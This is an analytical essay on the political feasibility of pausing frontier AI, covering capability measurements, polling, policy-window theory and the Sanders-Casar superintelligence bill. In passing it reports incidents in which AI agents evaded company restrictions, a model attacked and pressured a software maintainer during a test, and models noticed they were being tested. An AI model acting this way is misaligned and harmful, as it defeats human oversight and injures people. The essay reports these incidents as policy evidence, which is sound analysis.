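# Pausing AI Early or Late: Weak Evidence, Strong Incentives to Defect, and Which Delays Are Politically Achievable

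## What an AI pause is and what would make one politically feasible

An AI pause is a halt to training or developing AI models beyond a stated level of capability, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Proposals target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the development of their successors. Most would leave smaller models and everyday uses alone. The idea reached a wide audience in 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that asked AI companies to stop for six months. Thousands of scientists and business leaders signed it, but the companies did not stop.

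While AI is still fairly weak, few people or governments support a pause, because they can't yet see the danger. Once they can see it, the same systems are so valuable commercially and militarily that companies and states have strong reasons to refuse a pause, or to agree to one and then cheat. Whether a pause is achievable between these two stages depends partly on how we define "pause" and "politically feasible".

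### Pause, slowdown and ban

People who argue about an AI pause often mean different things by it. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Some meant a fixed stop of about six months, starting immediately. Others meant a "surgical" pause, which a leading developer would save until just before dangerous AI arrived. A third group wanted a halt until governments had set up a licensing agency, and a fourth wanted a total stop. Nobody in the debate would defend the plain six-month version, although many had signed the letter that asked for it. David Manheim, who took part, said afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, because many opponents were against something the supporters weren't proposing.

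A slowdown (some people say "pacing") is continued development at a deliberately reduced speed. A ban is a halt with no end date and no condition for lifting it, so development resumes only if someone repeals it. A ban may look exactly like a pause at first, but a pause for a set time lapses unless someone renews it. The distinction blurs when the condition for ending a pause is very demanding ("until the developers can prove the models safe"). It can also blur over time. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the same debate that supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, later became permanent. The distinction matters politically because a legislator who would vote for a six-month pause may not vote for an indefinite halt, which gives opponents a strong incentive to describe the pause as a ban.

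Whether a pause is feasible also depends on who pauses, and the answer may differ greatly for one company, one country and several countries. One company can stop without asking anybody. If it leads the field, it can use its lead for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. *Pause For Thought* gives the limiting case, in which a company two years ahead of its nearest rival can wait almost two years and still come first. One country can bind every company on its territory, probably by tracking the high-performance chips that training requires, but it can't bind companies elsewhere. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate, predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to labs in countries that hadn't paused, and that pressure to lift the pause would grow as those countries caught up. Several countries acting together can block some of these ways around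 a pause with export bans on chips and diplomatic pressure on states that stay out, but each then has to trust or check the others.

### Early and late

In this report, "early" and "late" refer to the state of the world rather than to dates. A pause is early if it begins before AI can do most AI research and before most people accept that AI is dangerous. It is late if it begins when AI does most AI research, or is about to, and when AI's economic and military value is obvious. The definitions refer to AI research because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. If that process starts, everything else could speed up too.

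Each definition covers both how capable AI is and what people believe about it, and one can change without the other. If AI became powerful while most people were still sceptical, the temptation to defect would be as strong as in a late pause, and support as weak as in an early one. A pause would probably have its best chance if alarm became widespread while systems were still fairly modest, because support would be stronger and the temptation to defect weaker.

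The best-known measure of AI capability is the "50% time horizon", proposed by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human typically needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well on work that calls for judgment. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon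 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the scale is also uneven, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

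Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a bigger problem by comparing estimates on METR's scale with data OpenAI and Google have released on how their models do on real research work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates, the METR-scale estimates of the task length the same models can handle are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the gap may arise because the METR-scale estimates are extrapolated from a composite benchmark index. Even with a generous discount for that, 27 hours on tidy tasks with checkable answers clearly doesn't mean 27 hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

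More direct evidence about AI research comes from one company, Anthropic, which opened internal data to METR's staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

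So December 2026 is close to the border between early and late, with capability further along than belief. Doubling the pace of research is a lot, but it doesn't mean that AI does most of the research, and the weak results on judgment suggest that people still do the part that is hardest to check. Whether AI is about to do most of it is arguable; one extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. AI's economic value is already plain, as Anthropic's blockbuster stock-market debut in November showed. Belief is less settled. Mowshowitz and Naam, writing twelve days apart and both aware of METR's work, came to nearly opposite conclusions about how near the critical point is. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

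### The argument that no moment is easy

The two-sided difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. Support for a pause rises with legible evidence of danger, meaning evidence that people outside the laboratories can see, understand and act on.
2. Legible evidence rises with AI capability.
3. The gain from defection, which means secretly or openly continuing development that one has agreed to stop, also rises with capability.
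4. Therefore no moment is easy: at low capability a pause lacks support, and at high capability it doesn't hold.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Let *A* be the level of capability at which support is strong enough for governments to adopt a pause, and *D* the level at which defection is so attractive that a pause collapses. Premises 1 to 3 imply that support and temptation both rise with capability, but not which threshold comes first. If *A* is lower than *D*, there is an interval in which governments are willing to adopt a pause and still able to keep it, and the two-sided difficulty amounts to advice to wait for that interval and then move quickly. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if we add the unstated premise that *A* is at or above *D*.

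The hidden premise is a factual claim, and people can partly change whether it is true. A warning shot (a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe) could lower *A* by persuading people sooner. Good verification (ways for each party to check that the others are keeping an agreement) could raise *D*. The visible premises are also open to doubt. Support for a pause may come from sources other than evidence of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who leads protests for a pause, argued in the 2023 debate that the public in most Western countries already dislikes AI and wants to stop it. Evidence can also lag behind capability when companies withhold it, as the Anthropic redactions show. And defection may not always grow more tempting, since a defector is also exposed to the dangers of what it builds.

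Even if the interval exists, it could be short in calendar time. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* and *D* lie a factor of eight apart on METR's scale. That is three doublings, which would take less than eleven months at 3.6 months each. Legislatures often need longer than that to pass a contested law, let alone to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the interval could close before anyone can use it. Fithian's result is also a reason not to treat equal multiples on the scale as equal steps.

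### Collingridge's dilemma

Other technologies presented this bind long before anyone proposed pausing AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible and reversible, so that people could correct mistakes once they noticed them, rather than relying on better prediction. *Look! It writes bad poetry!*, a 2023 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), applies the dilemma to AI. It starts from an interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw a mismatch between the pace of the technology and the pace at which institutions adapt.

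AI fits this pattern, with two important differences. In Collingridge's account, the early problem is ignorance. With AI, many people have predicted grave harms, often in detail, but they lack evidence that would convince everyone else. The late problem is also worse in one respect, because rivalry between countries adds to ordinary dependence on the technology. A country that restricts cars loses convenience and jobs, but it doesn't have to fear that a neighbour with more cars will dominate it, whereas countries do fear something similar with AI.

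The deepest difference is whether anyone would still be able to correct a mistake. An essay on anticipatory AI ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute grants that people are poor at predicting complex social change, but argues that designers have to deal with a technology's risks in advance if it is likely to do serious harm before anyone can develop a remedy. The two sides dispute whether advanced AI is such a technology. Belrose thinks that work on making models behave as intended is going fairly well and needs advanced models to experiment on. If that is right, AI is much closer to an ordinary Collingridge case, and learning by trial and error is reasonable. If the people who fear a catastrophe are right, Collingridge's advice to stay flexible is a reason to stop while stopping is still possible.

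### What "politically feasible" means

In politics, people often call a proposal infeasible when they mean that it is unwelcome. Philosophers have tried to give the word a stricter sense. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, begin with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They distinguish two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out altogether. Soft constraints, such as economic interests, institutions and culture, make success less likely, and they can change. The first test of feasibility is therefore whether an outcome is compatible with every hard constraint, which has a yes-or-no answer. The second is a matter of degree, and measures how likely an agent who tries to bring the outcome about is to succeed, given the soft constraints.

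An AI pause easily passes the first test, because no law of nature forces anyone to start the next training run. The second test matters more. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith argues that this is generally true in politics, where a yes-or-no answer is almost useless.

That paper makes two further points that apply to AI. The first is that an action is feasible only for some particular agent, and a group of people counts as an agent only if it has a way of making decisions together. In Lawford-Smith's example, a fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard's grapes before they spoil, but one picker can't, and neither can a group of people who won't coordinate. "Humanity could pause AI" names no agent in this sense. A company's board is an agent, as is a legislature or a group of states with a treaty body. The second point is that abilities change over time. Someone who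 speaks no Portuguese can enrol in a class today and so come to speak it. Similarly, a government that can't inspect data centres this year could train inspectors and be able to do it in a few years. Ability can also shrink. *Pause For Thought* notes that if chips and training methods keep improving, people will eventually be able to train powerful models on ordinary computers, and a halt that depends on controlling supercomputers will stop working.

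Judging feasibility by what happens when agents try misses whatever stops them from trying, a well-known objection that Wiens makes in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*. For an AI pause, those obstacles could be most of the problem. If we assume that the US and Chinese governments and every leading laboratory are seriously trying to pause, success looks likely, but we learn very little about whether a pause is feasible.

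Political feasibility here means the chance that the relevant governments or companies adopt a policy and keep to it if capable actors seriously try to achieve this. Those actors might be a bloc of legislators, a president or the head of a laboratory. Reluctance among the others whose agreement they need counts as a soft constraint and lowers the estimate. The estimate leaves out how likely anyone is to try, which a forecast of what will actually happen must include.

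People confuse feasibility in this sense with popularity, desirability and technical enforceability. Popularity helps, but a policy can poll well for years without any legislature passing it. Desirability is independent of feasibility, as Lawford-Smith insists. Belrose's belief that a pause would backfire is mainly a reason not to want one, and someone could share it and still think a pause quite achievable. A treaty could also be technically enforceable, with inspectors able to monitor every large chip cluster in the world, even if nobody will sign it. States can also agree to a treaty that proves unenforceable, as dozens did when they renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which was easy enough to sign but did not prevent the Second World War.

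### Expected delay

The pact illustrates why the chance of adoption isn't enough on its own. Being adopted and lasting are separate achievements, and a useful measure should count both:

expected delay = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the parties adopt the pause, and *H* is the average time, in months, that we should expect it to hold once they have. To work out *H* we need two more quantities. *L* is the planned length of the pause in months. *h* is the chance that it breaks down in any given month, whether through cheating, open withdrawal or early repeal, and for simplicity we take it to be the same every month. (Strictly *h* is a continuous rate, but when it is small the two are nearly equal.) The chance that the pause is still in force after *t* months is then e^(−*ht*), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole planned period, from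 the start to month *L*, gives

*H* = (1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*

If breakdown is very unlikely, *H* is close to *L*, so the pause lasts about as long as planned. As the planned length increases, *H* levels off at 1/*h*. Past a certain point, adding years to an agreement gains almost no time, and the only way to gain more is to make breakdown less likely.

An early pause has a low *p*, because few people support it, but perhaps also a low *h*. A late pause may have a higher *p* and a higher *h*. Which one has the larger expected delay depends on how quickly *p* and *h* change, and we can't determine that from the argument alone.

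The formula uses a constant *h*, which is doubtful on the argument's own terms. If hardware and methods improve during the pause, the temptation to break it should grow, and the formula will overstate how long a lengthy pause lasts. It could also understate this, since a rule that survives its first few years sometimes becomes routine. *p* also depends on *L*, because a longer pause is usually harder to get people to agree to. Finally, *H* counts the months in which the pause is in force, which may exceed the delay to any particular AI capability. Chips keep improving while training is paused, so developers could quickly make up some of the lost progress once the pause ends.

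## Why weak evidence holds back public and government support

Support for a pause involves four separate questions: whether evidence of danger exists, whether outsiders can understand it, whether the public agrees with a pause, and whether politicians make one a priority. The argument that no moment is easy for a pause doesn't distinguish among them. It starts from the premise that support rises with legible evidence of danger. If that is right, an early pause fails because the evidence is still too weak to persuade people. In the United States, however, public agreement is the only one of the four that is largely in place. Majorities have told pollsters since 2023 that they want AI slowed down, but Congress has not enacted a slowdown.

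### The letter of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt on more powerful systems. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, and Elon Musk, who founded a new AI company the same year. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly, but no government did.

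The signatories were arguing mostly from forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same difficulty in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that people who looked only at what AI could do in 2023 and 2024 saw something like the latest consumer app, and that most policymakers saw no reason to interfere. He adds that even a willing legislature would have struggled, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Weak evidence therefore reduces support for a pause and leaves its supporters unsure what to write into a law.

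Polls suggest that public opinion was not the obstacle to a pause. Polls taken soon after the letter found around 60% of Americans in favour of one. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group, includes a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down.

### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, conducted one of the largest recent polls in late September 2026. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is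 advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, and YouGov (2026), from around the start of June, report similar results.

None of those questions was about a specific policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, a licensing system, or nothing at all. Pollsters who asked about a pause found majorities of about the same size, as in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since its letter. In September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across the board. Common Dreams reported 68% in favour, including 63% of Republicans. Because the question combined the two policies, we can't tell which one people supported. The AI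 Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) instead made voters choose between policies.

| Poll and dates | Sample | What people were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
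| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults | Much the same | Too quickly: 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents, 66% of Republicans |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
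| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

These majorities have hardly changed in three years. Support for a pause was around 60% in 2023 and is around two-thirds now. There is no sign of a large change, though the poll questions are worded too differently to detect a small one. Meanwhile, according to Amodei, AI went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and the evidence of its power and risks became "undeniable".

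The idea that weak evidence holds back support looks wrong for the general public, or at least much too simple. Either the new evidence hasn't reached most people, or they had already made up their minds for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs or distrust of the companies. Evidence seems to have moved only those who were already watching closely, namely executives, laboratory staff and a few legislators.

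### Why agreement doesn't become law

A pause polls well partly because of the alternatives pollsters offer. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban. An identically worded ban on a local data centre got 57% support when the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

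In Congress the alternative to a pause is usually a milder rule, so the 21% is probably a better guide than the 63%. The popular versions of a pause also include the milder rule. Verasight's pause would last until stronger regulations are in place, and the Future of Life Institute's until safety is proven. Many people who say yes to these questions may only want the regulation.

Opinions on a subject this unfamiliar can also be shallow. When the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion. Support for slowing AI can't be that empty, since it has stayed steady across many pollsters and several years. But survey respondents don't have to give anything up to agree with a statement. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, which Public Citizen also cites, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow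 down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance.

Voters agree even less about who should act. Fox News found in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to staying ahead of countries like China. The same voters split almost evenly over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. There is therefore no obvious bloc of voters that would reward a politician for slowing AI.

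The largest gap is in salience, the weight people give an issue when deciding how to vote. On the day of the November midterms, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another AP-NORC survey in which living costs came well ahead of AI.

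A legislator can lose votes by backing a pause that most voters support, if the opponents care more. The Data for Progress result was 68% for and 25% against. Suppose, using invented figures, that the issue would decide the vote of 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents. Those supporters would make up about 1.4% of the electorate and those opponents 2.5%, so a legislator who only counts votes would side with the minority. Opponents of a pause plausibly do care more, because some of them have jobs or investments that depend on AI, while the benefit of a pause is spread over everybody and may never become visible.

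Data centres are the exception. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans oppose having one near them, and 48% of all adults strongly oppose it. Only 36% strongly favoured a pause in the Verasight survey. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People can see a large building going up without reading a technical report, and a local board usually has the power to refuse it. They can also oppose it without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. But a county that refuses a data centre doesn't pause AI development if the developer can build in the next county.

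### Evidence that stays inside the laboratories

Much of any new evidence that could make a pause a priority would have to come from the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, a former employer, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, responded that the risk from present models is low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

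On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

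Letters, warnings and resignations show outsiders that people inside AI companies are worried, but outsiders can't check whether the worry is justified because the companies keep the test results. They can also find reasons to discount the testimony. Staff who sign letters may not be typical of their colleagues, and a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises the product. A resignation is harder to dismiss because the person gives up a job. Even so, legislators need more than insiders' worry to hold a hearing, and anyone who wants to wait can reasonably ask to see the data first.

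AI companies are sometimes late to read their own evidence. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it emerged in July 2026 that over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders' office chose the most startling details for this political release, but if the timing is right, the evidence went unread for nearly two weeks.

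The lag between AI gaining a capability and outsiders seeing clear evidence of it may also grow. Axios reported that staff at AI companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do that, the models outsiders can try will fall further behind the most capable ones.

### Forecasters who expect more time

Legislators can also ask experts who aren't insiders. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when a panel polled in April and May expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by the end of the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Coxon, by contrast, warned that things could be out of control by the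 end of 2027.

The two sides disagree less than it appears from their dates, because "every occupation" is a very demanding standard. A pause would be late once AI could do most AI research, and AI could reach that point while still doing worse than good lawyers or teachers at their jobs. The panel also answered before the summer's incidents and METR's autumn measurements. Still, I doubt the different definitions explain all of a gap of more than twenty years.

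Disagreement among forecasters about AI timelines helps those who prefer to wait. A legislator who votes for a pause in 2026 and turns out to be twenty years early will have suffered politically for no visible benefit. A legislator who wants to put it off can cite respectable forecasters. If those forecasters are right, supporters of an early pause would also have to keep the public interested for decades.

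### How an incident can open a policy window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers one explanation for why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. It describes three streams that mostly develop separately: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and who holds office. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon. Advocates who have a proposal ready can use it, but those who only start drafting then are often too late.

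Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which draw attention to a problem. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or hints at greater harm to come, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a classic case. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. People already knew that oil spills were possible, but this one made the issue urgent when a proposal was already under discussion.

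A warning shot from AI would be a focusing event in this sense, but it could easily fail to have that effect. People may dispute the cause, since almost any AI failure also involves a human who gave the instructions or left a safeguard off. They may also get used to incidents. Sanders complains of a frightening new story "nearly every day", which is a bad sign if events focus attention partly because they are rare. Or people may blame one firm, and the natural remedy would then be to fix that firm.

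### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

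This is disturbing to specialists because the model did not act on its own stated judgment. But it is a weak focusing event, because nobody was hurt and sceptics can blame the test, which left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement less reassuring.

The autumn's cyberattacks did real damage, but they were weak evidence for a pause for a different reason. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, though how many involved AI is uncertain. On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. But the British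 agency also said that the attacks weren't novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Many attackers used cheap open models, which would stay in circulation even if frontier training halted. The attacks are therefore a good argument for patching software but only an indirect one for a pause.

OpenAI's hack of the AI startup Hugging Face had more effect. Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that the hack, together with signs of recursive self-improvement, convinced Amodei to call for a slower pace in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the call. The blame spread beyond OpenAI, at least among people who run similar firms and know they could have the next incident.

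Governments did much less. President Trump, who frames AI as a race with China, told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the American companies of fearmongering, although China's state security minister warned around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party. In Britain, King Charles planned a meeting of executives and officials. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing, so after the July incident outsiders had less access to one of their main sources of evidence.

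In Kingdon's terms, the incidents established a problem, but the political conditions for acting on it did not develop. The incidents put a slowdown on the agenda within about two months, which the 2023 letter had not done in three years. They did not lead to a binding limit on development anywhere in the United States.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The incidents did produce a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3 and released its text on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

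Sanders and Casar's bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

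Some AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Some natural allies also withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Voters expressed roughly the same preference when the AI Policy Institute let them choose between standards and a ban. Others, including people in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

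A more technical objection concerns where the bill draws its line. It also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first one listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes that capacity to today's models. If so, the bill would make current products illegal as well as stopping the next generation of AI, which is far harder to ask of a legislature. Amodei's drafting problem applies here too, because the evidence is now strong enough to produce a bill, but people still can't agree on a measurable line between what is tolerable and what isn't.

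### What the midterms changed

On November 3 the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs (groups that can spend without limit on elections) had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning (Molly White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The AI super PACs' largest general-election bet failed in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

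These election results suggest that a candidate can survive the industry's opposition, which makes supporting restrictions less politically risky. That could matter more to a nervous legislator than another poll. The results don't show that voters want a pause, though. Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost, but Republicans were losing all over the country, and White's totals include cryptocurrency money.

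The bill expires with the current Congress at the start of January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto whatever passes, and the Democrats can't override a veto without many Republican votes. Casar has already suggested a narrower bill. The day after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on RSI might even attract Republicans, according to Reason. The timing may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if easily understood evidence moves legislators who are already paying attention.

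The new majority's most useful power may be investigation, which *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists among the tools Democrats gain. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. If a committee obtained the internal test results that worry laboratory staff, other legislators and the public could judge them for the first time. The results might be more or less alarming than the rumours.

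## Whether an early pause uses up political support or builds it

Suppose the new Congress passed a pause in 2027, while most voters still ranked AI far below the cost of living. People who want AI slowed down disagree about whether this would make a second pause more or less likely a few years later, when models are much stronger.

In the spending model, an early pause uses up political support because politicians and the public will tolerate only so many months of restriction. If nothing alarming happens in that time, they will be slower to agree to another pause. In the building model, a first pause increases support for later ones. It leaves behind inspectors, legal definitions and contacts between governments, and it shows people who thought AI was unstoppable that governments can stop it.

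Both effects could be real at once, so their sizes matter. Let *H*₁ be the number of months an early pause would hold on average, and *H*₂ the number for a later one. If the early pause lowers the chance of the later one from *q* to *q′*, it gains time overall when

*H*₁ > (*q* − *q′*) × *H*₂

If the early pause would last six months and the later one two years, pausing early reduces the expected total pause time only if it cuts the chance of the later pause by more than 25 percentage points. In the building model, an early pause raises that chance (*q′* is larger than *q*), so there is no trade-off. People who prefer to wait usually think a month of pause is worth more once models can help with safety research. If a late month is worth three early ones, the early pause is a mistake if it cuts the chance of the later one by a little over 8 points.

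### Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, defended the view that an early pause builds political support in a short essay in June 2026. She answers four reasons people give for wanting a pause, but not yet.

People who want to wait say that a pause at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. Grace answers that a pause can't take effect the moment governments decide on it, and that AI will keep getting more dangerous until it does.

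People who favor a later pause also assume, often without saying so, that there is a fixed amount of "pausing credit", perhaps a few months' worth. Grace thinks instead that a pause now would greatly raise the chance of another one later. A major obstacle today is that people believe a pause is impossible, and a pause would prove them wrong. It would also create the machinery for stopping and give everyone practice before the time when stopping mattered most.

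Grace expects an early pause to build political support, though some fear a backlash if AI turns out not to look very dangerous. She thinks the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless because it has accepted that technological progress can't be stopped. She expects people to become more active if they see institutions change the course of a technology. She disagrees with those who say today's models aren't dangerous, arguing that some seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting until we are confident means starting very late.

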